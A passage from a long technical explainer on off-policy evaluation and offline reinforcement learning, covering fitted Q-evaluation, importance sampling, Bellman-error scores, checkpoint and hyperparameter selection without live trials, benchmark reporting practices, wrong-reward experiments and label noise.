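2. For each recorded step, take the situation s, the action a, the reward r and the next situation s′. Compute the training target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action the target policy would take next and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards.
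3. Train the network to predict these training targets from s and a.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times with the updated network.
5. Average the predicted value of the target policy's first action over the recorded starting situations.

This lets the hospital combine parts of different patients' records. Suppose that 70% of patients given drug A became stable. Among other patients who received the target policy's second treatment, 90% of the stable ones and 50% of the unstable ones survived. The hospital can then estimate the survival rate for drug A followed by that treatment as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%, even if no patient received the whole sequence.

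The calculation assumes that "stable" and "unstable" describe everything about the patient that affects what happens next. It also requires records of the actions each candidate policy would take. Where these are missing, the network must extrapolate, and step 2 uses the extrapolated values to calculate the values of earlier decisions.

A doubly robust estimate uses both predictions and weights. For a single decision, it is

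estimate = average prediction for the target policy + average of w × (observed − predicted) over the records

If the predictor gives 0.70 and the weighted errors average +0.05, the estimate is 0.75. Only the predictor or the weights need to be correct, because correct weights remove the predictor's bias, and a correct predictor's errors average zero under any weights. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) extended the method and reported mean squared errors that were often orders of magnitude lower than with earlier methods. But if the predictor is poor and nearly all the weights are zero, combining them doesn't help much.

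Whether a doubly robust estimate is unbiased also depends on whether the policy was fixed in advance. According to *Unbiased Estimation of the Value of an Optimized Policy* (2018), the estimate remains unbiased for an optimised policy if the policy's decision about each person, and the predictions for that person, are independent of the treatment the person received. One way to ensure this is to keep separate records for evaluation. Choosing the highest of 20 estimates then brings back the winner's curse, because the highest estimate tends to be too high.

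### Checking a value function against itself

Many training methods produce a value function along with each policy, so it's tempting to check that function directly. A policy's true value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = average of r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

The Bellman error is the mean squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. It is hard to estimate because the right-hand side is an average over all possible next outcomes, and each logged record contains only one.

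Suppose patients in state A move to B or C with equal probability. Everyone in B recovers, for a reward of 1, and nobody in C does. Half the recorded steps start in A, and the other half start in B or C. The table compares the true value function with a blurred one for γ = 1.

| Value function | A | B | C | Bellman error | Squared one-step error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.125 |
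| Blurred | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.063 |

The last column measures error using the single next state in each record, which makes the wrong function look twice as good as the true one. The true function is off by 0.5 at every step from A because the next value is always 1 or 0. The blurred function is off by only 0.25 because its values for the next states are closer together. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) explain in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* that the squared one-step error equals the Bellman error plus a variance term that differs between candidates. An unbiased estimate without that term generally needs two independent outcomes from the same situation and action, but each patient goes through a situation only once. This problem does not arise when an action taken in a given situation always has the same result.

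Even a Bellman error computed exactly doesn't show whether a policy is good, because a bad policy can have an accurate value function. To choose between policies, researchers often use a version of the Bellman equation in which the next action is the one with the highest Q-value. Only the optimal policy's value function satisfies this version everywhere, so the error in it is informative if one candidate comes close to that function. Researchers usually can't check this from the logged data.

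### Why an unbiased estimate can favour the worse policy

Choosing the policy with the higher estimated value can select the worse of two policies most of the time, even when the estimates are right on average. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, call a selection method unfair if it selects the worse policy most of the time. This can happen even with live trials. If one policy always gets a reward of 0.40 and another gets 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 otherwise, the second is better on average, but the first will get the higher reward 55% of the time when each is tried once.

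Importance sampling makes this much worse. In one of Doroudi and colleagues' examples, an agent moves along a chain of ten states for 200 steps. Going left earns 1 and returns the agent to the start. Going right earns nothing until the last state, where every further step right earns 10. The behaviour policy picks directions at random. One target policy goes left 99% of the time, and the other goes right 99% of the time. By a rough calculation, the second earns more than eight times as much as the first.

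With 1,000 recorded episodes, importance sampling gave the worse policy the higher estimate about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling did so about 95% of the time. Random movement often earns the small reward for going left but seldom includes the long run of right turns that leads to the large reward. The better policy's estimate is therefore usually too low, but a few data sets give estimates so large that the average across data sets equals the true value.

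Episodes of different lengths cause a related problem, because each extra step multiplies the weight by another ratio, and in a typical episode most of these ratios are below one. In another example, half the episodes last 2 steps and half last 80. One policy does well on the short episodes and has a true value of about 1.4. The other does well on the long ones and has a true value of about 39.5. The median importance-sampling estimates were 0.98 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The same could happen with a chatbot or an educational game, where a bad policy produces short episodes by making people leave early.

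To reduce this bias, Doroudi and colleagues estimate performance separately for each episode length and then combine the results. This worked well in their examples but lacks the guarantees of their more cautious methods.

### Can the estimates rank real candidates?

The hospital only needs the top-ranked policy to be good, not accurate value estimates. Ranking quality is usually measured by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order but can be high even when the top-ranked policy is bad. If an estimator puts the worst of 256 policies first and all the others in perfect order, a developer who trusts the ranking will deploy the worst policy, even though the rank correlation is 0.98.

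In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) tested both ranking and selection with 256 policies per task. The tasks were simulated and included a robot arm that puts a block in a box and a humanoid that moves along a corridor using camera images. The policies came from three training algorithms with different network sizes, learning rates and lengths of training, so choosing a policy included choosing when to stop training. The researchers ran each policy for 100 episodes to measure its actual value, which the selection methods didn't use.

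The value functions left over from training overestimated nearly every policy. The overestimation was worst for D4PG, an algorithm that doesn't keep the policy close to the recorded actions. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policy seemed to be the best but was actually the worst. Training a new value function by fitted Q-evaluation greatly reduced the overestimation and improved the ranking. Rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks for the two algorithms that keep policies close to the data, but it remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks.

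The average predicted value at the start of an episode ranked policies best. A score based on the difference between successful and ordinary episodes ranked them less well, and the average one-step error did poorly. Paine and colleagues concluded that offline selection "is within reach, even in challenging tasks".

Their main measure of regret compares the best of the five highest-ranked policies with the best of all 256. That regret was often close to zero, but finding the best of the five requires live trials, so the measure makes choosing a policy from logged data alone look easier than it is. They also worked only in simulation and did not study how much data a developer would need.

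Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, they prove that selection needs about as much data as evaluation in the worst case. This is because a method that always picks the better of two policies can also be used to measure an unknown policy's value. To do this, someone can add a new first decision, either to take a fixed reward and stop or to continue with the policy, and use the method to compare the two options. If the method picks the policy over a reward of 50, the value is above 50, and the next comparison can use 75. Seven comparisons narrow a value between 0 and 100 to a range of less than one point.

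A selection method that worked on every problem would also solve every evaluation problem, and some of these need exponentially many episodes. With A actions and a horizon of H, choosing a policy within ε of the best candidate can take at least on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms. Selection can be much easier in particular cases, such as when all the candidates are equally good, so that any choice is right even if their values are hard to estimate.

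#### When Bellman errors help

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues also show when a Bellman-error score can work. The regret of the chosen policy is at most

2H√(C(ε_sub + ε_est))

with high probability. C measures how poorly the data cover the candidates and an optimal policy, ε_est is the error in estimating the Bellman error, and ε_sub is the smallest Bellman error among the candidates. More data reduce ε_est but not ε_sub. If one candidate's values are 100 times the optimal ones, its Bellman error is huge, but it still ranks the actions perfectly. The score would reject it in favour of a slightly noisy value function with a worse policy, even with unlimited data.

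One study compared fitted Q-evaluation with its own Bellman-error method on two simple control problems. The Bellman-error method often did better with few episodes, while fitted Q-evaluation depended less on having data from an optimal policy. When fitted Q-evaluation failed, this was often because it badly overestimated one candidate policy. Using fitted Q-evaluation to shortlist ten policies and then choosing among them by Bellman error worked better than either method alone.

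Neither method reliably beat a random choice on the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, where the candidates differed in training length and one other setting. In one group of early Breakout checkpoints, the Bellman-error method tended to pick the least trained, because their value functions still predicted small values and so had small errors. A developer using this score to decide when to stop would have stopped too early for a reason unrelated to performance.

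The two studies differ in tasks, training algorithms and data, so they don't show exactly why fitted Q-evaluation did much better in one than the other. Coverage is a likely reason. Paine and colleagues got their best results with policies that stayed close to the recorded actions, and Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues did not control whether their Atari data covered the candidate policies.

### Who chooses the evaluator's settings?

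Fitted Q-evaluation trains a neural network, so someone has to choose the network's size, learning rate and training time. Paine and colleagues used default settings and found that training time made little difference in most of the cases they checked, but they left the general question open. A hospital that uses this method is relying on one training run to choose between others, and it still needs a way to choose the evaluator. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask of these evaluators, "who tunes their hyperparameters?" Live trials would settle the question, and many researchers tune their methods that way, but the hospital is trying to avoid them. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that existing approaches have no principled way to tell whether the records are sufficient.

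Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to escape this regress by using the candidates to test each other. Their method compares value functions in pairs:

1. Put two recorded steps in the same group if both value functions give them nearly the same values.
2. Within each group, average the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation.
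3. Measure how far the candidate's own values are from these averages.
4. Repeat this with every other candidate as the partner, and keep the largest error as the score.
5. Choose the candidate with the lowest score.

If one of the pair is the true optimal value function, all the steps in a group have nearly the same true value, so averaging removes noise without distorting the result. One setting still has to be chosen, which is how finely to round the values in step 1. Zhang and Jiang tried several levels of rounding and kept the one with the smallest error. This worked almost as well as the best rounding chosen with hindsight.

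On Atari games, Zhang and Jiang's method did about as well with 50,000 recorded steps as fitted Q-evaluation did with a million. It failed on simulated robots with continuous movements, where the value functions left over from training were too inaccurate. They then ran fitted Q-evaluation with several settings for each policy and used a version of their method to choose between the results. This did about as well as the best single setting, without anyone having to know which setting was best.

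The method makes the regress less serious but doesn't end it. Someone still has to choose which settings to try, and at least one of them must work. The evidence is also mixed, since Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the pairwise method did about as well as the naive one-step error in their control problems.

Recent work replaces the groups with a simpler test. For each candidate Q_i, Liu, Zhao and colleagues compute

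score(Q_i) = largest, over candidates Q_k, of |average of Q_k(s, a) × (Q_i(s, a) − r − γQ_i(s′, π(s′)))|

Because the one-step error isn't squared, positive and negative noise can cancel. In the example with states A, B and C, the true function scores 0 and the blurred one 0.0625, so this test ranks them correctly. In theory, halving the error takes about four times as much data, versus 16 times for the earlier pairwise method. The guarantee assumes that the true value function is among the candidates, and it weakens when candidates are very similar.

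Van der Laan and colleagues compare candidates using the differences between them, with a penalty for large differences. Their guarantee doesn't require any candidate to be exactly right, and it can hold when candidates are nearly the same, as they often are when two settings differ only slightly. In tests on simulated robots, the simplest version of their method was about as good as Liu, Zhao and colleagues' method, and often better on one of the robots. This version needs a technical condition on how the target policy relates to the data. The version without that condition needs estimates of how often the target policy would reach each situation. These methods choose an evaluator for a given policy, so the hospital would still have to compare the policies afterwards.

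### Language models

A developer can usually generate answers from a new checkpoint safely, or replay logged work tasks with it before release. Human ratings of the new answers are often missing, because people rated the answers of an older model. The older model is then the behaviour policy and the new checkpoint is the target policy.

Importance weights quickly become useless for text. If the new model is 2% less likely than the old one to choose each word of a 500-word answer, the answer's weight is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. Developers who use a model through a company's service may not have the probabilities needed to compute the weights.

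*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) replaces these weights with a measure of similarity in meaning. It turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together. It then weights the human-rated answers so that, as a group, they resemble the new model's answers as closely as possible. An automatic judge scores the new answers, and the weighted differences between human and judge ratings correct those scores, as in a doubly robust estimate.

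They tested the method on human preference data from Chatbot Arena. Its estimates of how often people preferred GPT-4's answers were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for an ordinary doubly robust estimate and 15.3 for a much larger judge model used alone. On another benchmark, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target, the error was 10.3 points. In the fine-tuning runs that Chang and colleagues studied, the best and worst checkpoints were typically only 3.5 points apart in accuracy. Errors of 5 to 10 points would make such checkpoints hard to rank unless every checkpoint had nearly the same error.

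The method assumes that the judge makes similar mistakes on answers with similar meanings. This assumption could fail if a new checkpoint has learned to write answers that resemble good ones but contain errors. The method also covers only single answers, and Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on recorded episodes of agents that act over many steps. The agent takes an action, the simulator predicts what the agent would see next, and this repeats until the episode ends. They compared this method with older estimators on four benchmarks, including web shopping and household tasks, using six sets of policies.

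| Estimator | Mean rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator | 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 | 0.00 to 0.97 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 to 0.82 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 to 0.40 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 to 0.21 |

The result is promising, but the policies were easy to rank. Five of the six sets contained only five policies, made by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of one agent's actions with random ones. Checkpoints from one run differ much less than these policies do. With so few policies, the correlations are imprecise, and one 95% interval runs from −0.91 to 1.00. Liu, Xiong and colleagues attribute the positive results for weighted importance sampling partly to ties caused by numerical rounding.

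Evidence from real users is even scarcer. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses logs from 23 sessions to evaluate a coach's choice of tool and style one turn at a time, and makes no claim about the value of a policy over a whole conversation. Ratings can also mislead when the log doesn't record why people chose a model. For example, if people send their hardest questions to the strongest model, its ratings will understate its quality. One remedy is to assign models at random for a small share of requests and combine the results with the larger log.

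### Choosing cautiously and buying a few trials

An estimate for a policy unlike the behaviour policy is usually less certain than one for a similar policy. Choosing the highest estimate therefore often means choosing one of the least reliable. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) contrasts this greedy choice with a pessimistic one, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty first. If the penalty is the margin of error, the hospital is choosing by a lower confidence bound:

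| Policy | Estimate | Margin of error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Doctors' current practice | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

The greedy choice is A and the pessimistic one is B. If every policy's true value lies within its margin of the estimate, the regret of the pessimistic choice is at most twice the best policy's margin. The regret of the greedy choice can be as large as the best policy's margin plus the chosen policy's margin, so a single candidate with poor coverage can lead to a very bad decision. However, a policy that is much better than current practice but rarely matches the records will have a wide margin, so the pessimistic rule will seldom choose it.

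For importance sampling, Doroudi and colleagues give a rule that chooses one of two policies only if its lead exceeds

(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂) × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

where w₁ and w₂ are the largest possible weights, V₁ and V₂ the largest possible rewards, and δ is the permitted chance of choosing the worse policy. Otherwise it makes no choice. For a single decision between two actions, with success rates as the values and a δ of 5%, about 3,000 episodes bring the required lead down to 0.1. For the ten-step example, this takes about 774 million episodes, and with 1,000 the required lead is 88, although no two success rates can differ by more than 1. Doroudi and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are usually too loose to be practical. Tighter bounds exist, but a margin that covers only random error gives no protection against hidden reasons for the doctors' choices or a badly fitted value function.

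If a few real trials are possible, the records can help choose which policies to test. Suppose a robotics company has 20 policies and can run 100 trials. With five trials each, it would rank a policy with an 80% success rate above one with a 70% rate only about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. If the records narrow the choice to those two, it can give each 50 trials and will choose correctly about 88% of the time. The shortlist only has to include a good policy, and Paine and colleagues found that offline estimates could often produce such a shortlist.

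The company can also decide on each trial after seeing the result of the last one. *Active Offline Policy Selection* starts from the offline estimates and updates them as results come in. It assumes that policies which choose similar actions will perform similarly, so a trial of one policy gives information about others. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest a similar approach for language-model agents, with live runs only for the policies that rank highest or are hardest to tell apart.

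A promising policy with a wide margin of error is worth testing before it is deployed, because a trial will narrow the margin. In the table above, the robotics company might test A next. The hospital could do so only if it had other grounds for thinking A was safe, since A's lower bound of 0.55 is well below what the doctors already achieve.

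## How have selection procedures hidden failures in offline reinforcement learning?

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns only from recorded episodes. Researchers who develop training methods can usually still test the trained policies because they work in simulators, whereas the hospital can't test its policies on patients. Many researchers train dozens of policies with different settings, such as the learning rate or network size, run each one in the simulator, and publish the best result. A user who has only the recordings can train the same policies but can't reliably tell which one produced the published score.

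*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) points out that papers rarely report how many live trials they used for selection. Researchers still select this way. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) describes choosing one setting by running each candidate policy for 100 simulated episodes and keeping the one with the highest reward. *Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tuning on two representative tasks in each domain. A user could copy this second procedure only if they had similar tasks to experiment on.

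Researchers also use live evaluation to choose checkpoints. *Boosting Continuous Control with Consistency Policy* (2023) reports a "best" score, the highest that any checkpoint reached in live evaluation, and a "final" score from the end of training, and it compares methods by their best scores. According to the paper, the two scores usually agree unless training is unstable and performance collapses late in the run. The best score hides this collapse, which would affect a user who can't run live trials to find a better checkpoint.

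### The ranking depends on how many policies a user can try

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, suggest reporting what a user could expect with a limited number of live trials. Suppose a researcher has trained N policies and measured their true performance, from V₁ (the lowest) to V_N (the highest). A user picks B of them at random, tries each one, and keeps the best. The expected result is

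expected best of B = Σ V_i × [(i/N)^B − ((i − 1)/N)^B]

The bracket is the probability that policy i is the best of the B that the user picks. The formula allows the user to pick the same policy twice. In this invented example, each method has produced three policies:

| Policies tried | Method X (55, 60, 65) | Method Y (10, 40, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 62.2 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 63.3 | 81.1 |

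A paper that reported only the best policies would give 65 for X and 100 for Y. But a user who can deploy only one policy, without testing it first, should prefer X.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found the same reversal in published results for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They compared behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular offline method.

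| Policies tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |

With three trials each, behavioral cloning is 5% ahead of CQL. The usual comparison would show CQL 30% ahead, 2,832 to 2,179, because it would use 30 settings for CQL and only three for cloning. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also ran their own tests on financial trading, energy management and industrial control, with the same number of settings for every method, and cloning was again competitive when few trials were available.

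Their calculation counts policies rather than episodes, and it assumes that trying a policy reveals its true performance. In their own tests, they averaged results over 100 episodes and three seeds for each setting. A robotics company that can run only 100 episodes in total would learn much less. The calculation also leaves out any harm from trying bad policies, which they acknowledge limits its use in fields such as healthcare.

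### When more trials lead to a worse choice

Jackson and colleagues count single episodes instead. Their protocol works as follows:

1. For each algorithm, draw 20 combinations of settings from a fixed range and train a policy with each.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the results.
3. Pick eight of the policies at random and simulate a user who tries them one episode at a time. The user always tries the policy with the highest upper confidence bound, which is its average so far plus a margin that shrinks with more trials.
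4. After each episode, find the policy that looks best to the user and record its true average performance.
5. Repeat the simulation 500 times.

The range of settings has to be the same for every task. Researchers had often changed it from task to task, which in effect gave each task its own method.

None of the ten algorithms tested did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC and IQL were the strongest. ReBRAC led at some number of trials on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. Three others learn a simulator from the recordings and train the policy inside it. On the datasets that didn't involve walking or running, these three never ranked above sixth and didn't beat cloning at any number of trials. The papers that introduced them had tested them only on simulated walking and running tasks, which hid this weakness.

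On some datasets, the user's choice got worse after more trials. Jackson and colleagues traced this to "distractor policies", which score lower on average than the best policies but have a higher maximum score. Suppose a good policy always scores 90, and a distractor scores 100 with probability 0.4 and 50 otherwise, for an average of 70. A user who tries each once will prefer the distractor 40% of the time. With four distractors, at least one scores 100 about 87% of the time, and the expected average score of the user's choice falls from 82 to about 73. Further trials of each policy would correct the mistake. But a user with few episodes may do better by testing fewer policies, and a paper that averages hundreds of episodes per policy would not reveal the problem.

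### A larger test in 2026

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies using ten algorithms on 114 datasets. In 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, performance varied more between settings than between random seeds. This fell to 83% after they removed outliers, and the two kinds of variation were about equal among the best quarter of settings. A paper that repeats one setting with many seeds can therefore report a small margin of error without examining the larger source of variation.

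Tuning also changed which algorithms looked best. Omi and colleagues compared tuned policies with ones trained on published settings across 49 datasets, and IQL overtook BCQ with tuning. On tasks with continuous movements, trying 25 to 50 settings produced most of the improvement in the best score, but the ranking of the algorithms took more settings to stabilize.

Researchers can also select a favourable result, even by accident, through their choice of datasets. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 continuous-control datasets. With 12 datasets, about as many as some influential papers have used, the winning algorithm differed from the overall winner 23.8% of the time on both of their summary measures. With 20, it differed 15.5% of the time. By searching through the subsets, they found small benchmarks on which each of three algorithms was, in turn, the clear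 winner.

Their own scores still depend on live trials. A full search covered about 200 settings, and they ran each resulting policy for 100 episodes, or about 20,000 episodes for one algorithm on one dataset. They used these searches to derive default settings for new tasks, which could help a user who can't run such trials.

Choosing an algorithm from the benchmark is harder to justify. Omi and colleagues grouped the datasets by the source of the recordings, such as people, scripted controllers or trained policies, and compared the algorithms' rankings between groups. Agreement averaged about 0.17, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Random groups of the same sizes agreed more, at 0.26. So the hospital can't assume that the algorithm that learns best from machine-generated data will also learn best from doctors' records.

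Some recent work explicitly includes the trials in the method. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with several offline policies and a fixed budget of live interaction. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes and tests whichever policy has the most promising forecast until the budget runs out. Readers can then see how much live interaction the final score required.

### Neighbouring checkpoints can behave very differently

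Reporting the best checkpoint does more harm when performance jumps around during training. *For SALE* (2023) measured such jumps in reinforcement learning generally and found that, after an evaluation late in training, there was about a 30% chance that at least one of the next ten evaluations would be at least 50% worse.

Published curves often hide these drops in score because they average several runs. For example, if each of ten runs scores 20 at one of its ten checkpoints and 100 at the rest, and the bad checkpoint is different in each run, the average is 92 at every checkpoint. The published curve is then flat, although every run collapsed once.

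*A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that an offline policy's performance can depend on exactly where training stops. A developer with live access to the environment who finds a bad policy can return to an earlier checkpoint or keep training, but without that access they have to commit to one checkpoint before seeing it act.

Common signals such as training and validation error may not show whether a policy is good. *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025) describes a training run in which the policy from iteration 18 was good and the one from iteration 19 was bad. The researchers saved the values the network was learning to predict at each iteration, then retrained it on the same values with 100 different seeds. The resulting policies still varied widely. Training and validation error did not correlate with performance, and changing the patience of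 the early-stopping rule made no significant difference. The researchers used the environment's exact equations, so errors in a learned model of the environment can't explain the result.

The best checkpoint may also depend on which part of the task matters most. *NFQ2.0* (2025) describes an offline run that trained policies to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it. The policy after about 88 updates swung the pole up more consistently, while the one after about 264 updates balanced it more accurately. The researchers had to run both policies to discover this difference.

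Choosing a checkpoint is also hard for robots that learn from human demonstrations. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) found large changes in success rate from one epoch to the next, measured over 50 trials per checkpoint. Some of this must be noise, since 50 trials leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points when the success rate is near one half. But selecting by validation loss would also have consistently picked checkpoints that were too early, because the loss was lowest at epochs 100 to 300 and the best performance came much later.

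Even a complete record of a successful run may not be enough to reproduce its checkpoints. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) tests this with language models by repeating a run's reinforcement-learning updates on its saved answers, with the same starting model, data order and settings. The replay would produce the same model if the calculations were also identical, but tiny numerical differences make the new model diverge from the original, and the saved answers then fit it less and less well. With one training method, the divergence grew by several orders of magnitude while performance collapsed.

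### When the estimated value rises and the policy gets worse

A developer who can't run the policy may judge it by the value function learned in training, but the function's estimates can rise while the policy gets worse. Suppose that every recorded action in some situation is worth 0.6, and that an unrecorded action is worth 0.1 but has an estimated value of 0.9. Training makes the policy prefer the action with the highest estimate, so the estimated value of the situation rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while its true value falls to 0.1. Offline training can't correct the estimate by trying the action and observing the low reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

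Errors in the estimated values of actions spread to the estimates for earlier situations. Each round of training favours actions whose estimated values are too high, and the errors grow because the next round reuses the same data and starts from the old estimates. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) calls this iterative error exploitation.

CQL is designed to prevent this. It trains the value function to reduce

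α × (average Q of high-valued actions − average Q of recorded actions) + ½ × average squared one-step error

The first part lowers the estimates for actions that look too good and raises those for recorded actions, and α sets the strength of this correction. With too much training, the correction can go too far. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that the recorded actions then get the highest estimates, so the policy returns to imitating the recordings, including their mistakes. The low estimates for other actions also spread back through the value function, and the average value of the recorded actions starts to fall.

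One rule for choosing a checkpoint without live trials is to track the average Q-value of the recorded actions during training. If the average rises and then falls, the developer keeps the checkpoint at the peak, or sometimes the one just after it.

Kumar and colleagues tested the rule on a real robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it in a tray. The training data were 200 recorded attempts, 35% of which had succeeded. The rule chose the checkpoint from epoch 50, which succeeded in 7 of 9 trials. Checkpoints from epochs 75, 100 and 200 succeeded in 4, 4 and 2 of 9. With so few trials, the difference between 7 and 4 is weak evidence. If two equally good checkpoints had 11 successes between them, the first would still do at least this much better about one time in six. In simulated tasks, the chosen checkpoints were close to the best in the run, which also supports the rule.

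On two tasks with another robot, the average Q-value never fell, yet the policy failed all 12 trials on each, so the absence of a fall doesn't mean that a policy is good. The workflow has a separate check for this case. The training errors were large, which suggested that the network was too small. A larger network succeeded in 9 of 12 trials on one task and 8 of 12 on the other. Kumar and colleagues describe their guidelines as heuristic and tested them only on CQL and one related algorithm. The checkpoint rule also depends on a suitable α.

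The rule compares checkpoints from the same run, whereas *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) uses average value to choose between bus-holding policies trained with different settings. This avoids live trials, but Paine and colleagues found that training can inflate the estimates for some policies more than for others, so the policy with the highest value may be the one with the most inflated estimate.

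### Good scores from the wrong reward

A policy can even do well in live trials without having learned from the intended reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained ordinary offline algorithms on the altered data and scored the policies by the true reward. The table gives the results for one of these algorithms, ATAC, on two hopper datasets. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

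| Training reward | "Medium" dataset | "Medium-replay" dataset |
|---|---|---|
| True | 84.8 | 101.5 |
| Zero | 94.0 | 65.7 |
| Random | 92.3 | 77.2 |
| Negated | 91.5 | 48.1 |
| *Policies that produced the data* | 44.3 | 15.0 |
| *Behaviour cloning* | 53.3 | 26.7 |

On the medium dataset, all three wrong rewards produced better policies than the true reward. The hopper learned to move forward well even when its reward penalised moving forward.

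Li and colleagues attribute this to cautious algorithms combined with helpful data. Offline algorithms avoid actions whose consequences the data don't cover, often by assuming the worst about them. In the hopper data, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings come from robots that stayed upright and moved well. A policy that stays within the data in the long run therefore keeps hopping.

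An algorithm's caution about anything outside the data can outweigh a negated reward. Suppose each step of hopping is worth −0.5, and the algorithm assumes −1 per step for anything outside the data. With a discount of 0.99, hopping forever is worth −0.5/(1 − 0.99), or −50. Falling after ten steps is worth about −95, because each later step counts as −1, so the algorithm still chooses hopping. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If every policy that stays within the data performs nearly as well as the best one, a sufficiently cautious algorithm will find a good policy whatever the rewards in the data are.

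The effect disappears when the data allow many ways to stay safe. The medium-replay data come from policies of widely varying quality, and the true reward helped a lot there. On a simulated running task where every episode has the same length, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the data or behavior cloning. The effect also depends on the algorithm. On the medium dataset for a two-legged walker, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward but between 1 and 15 with the wrong ones.

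A high score on the medium hopper dataset is poor evidence that an algorithm learned from the reward. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. On the medium-replay data, ATAC scores 53 points higher with the true reward than with the worst of the wrong ones, but on the medium data it scores 7 points lower. Plain behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards, also did well in 2026 tests by Omi and colleagues, coming second among five methods on Atari games.

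The wrong-reward policies did benefit from the true reward, because Li and colleagues used live scores to choose how cautious each algorithm should be. For ATAC, they tried four strengths of caution on every dataset with every reward and kept the one with the highest true score. Choosing among four settings can't teach a policy to hop, so the data and the caution must explain most of the result. But a user with only the mislabelled data couldn't have made that choice. The choice was also unreliable because they tuned with only two seeds per setting, which left it open to the winner's curse. One policy trained on random rewards averaged 101.1 during tuning and 58.8 on ten new seeds.

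The caution of the algorithm and the limits of the data are enough to explain why a hopper can still move forward after training on a negated reward, so this behaviour doesn't show that the policies had hidden aims. The experiments show that a good score can hide a wrong reward, just as a best-checkpoint score can hide an unstable run. They used specialised policies in simulators, and they provide no evidence about whether a deployed language model has aims that its developer doesn't know about.

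Changing the reward may not change the behaviour much if the data allow only one way of acting. Li and colleagues warn that a policy can therefore learn social biases from its data that new reward labels may not remove. Changing the data is more direct but does not fully solve the problem. When they deleted every unsafe step from 16 datasets of simulated driving and navigation, ATAC still exceeded the safety limit on seven, even with settings chosen by live trials. The best specialised safety method for each dataset, trained on the full data, exceeded it on nine.

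## Which signals can guide stopping when trusted labels are missing?

A developer without trusted labels often has untrusted ones, such as answers from hurried annotators or a weaker model. These labels can still guide the choice of checkpoint if their mistakes are random, even if there are many mistakes. A few mistakes can do more harm if they follow a pattern the model can learn.

### Random and systematic label errors

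Suppose a classifier chooses between k classes, and each validation label is wrong with probability e. A wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other k − 1 classes, whatever the example looks like. A model with true accuracy a can match a label in two ways. Both can be right, which has probability a(1 − e), or both can make the same mistake, which has probability (1 − a)e/(k − 1). So

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/(k − 1)

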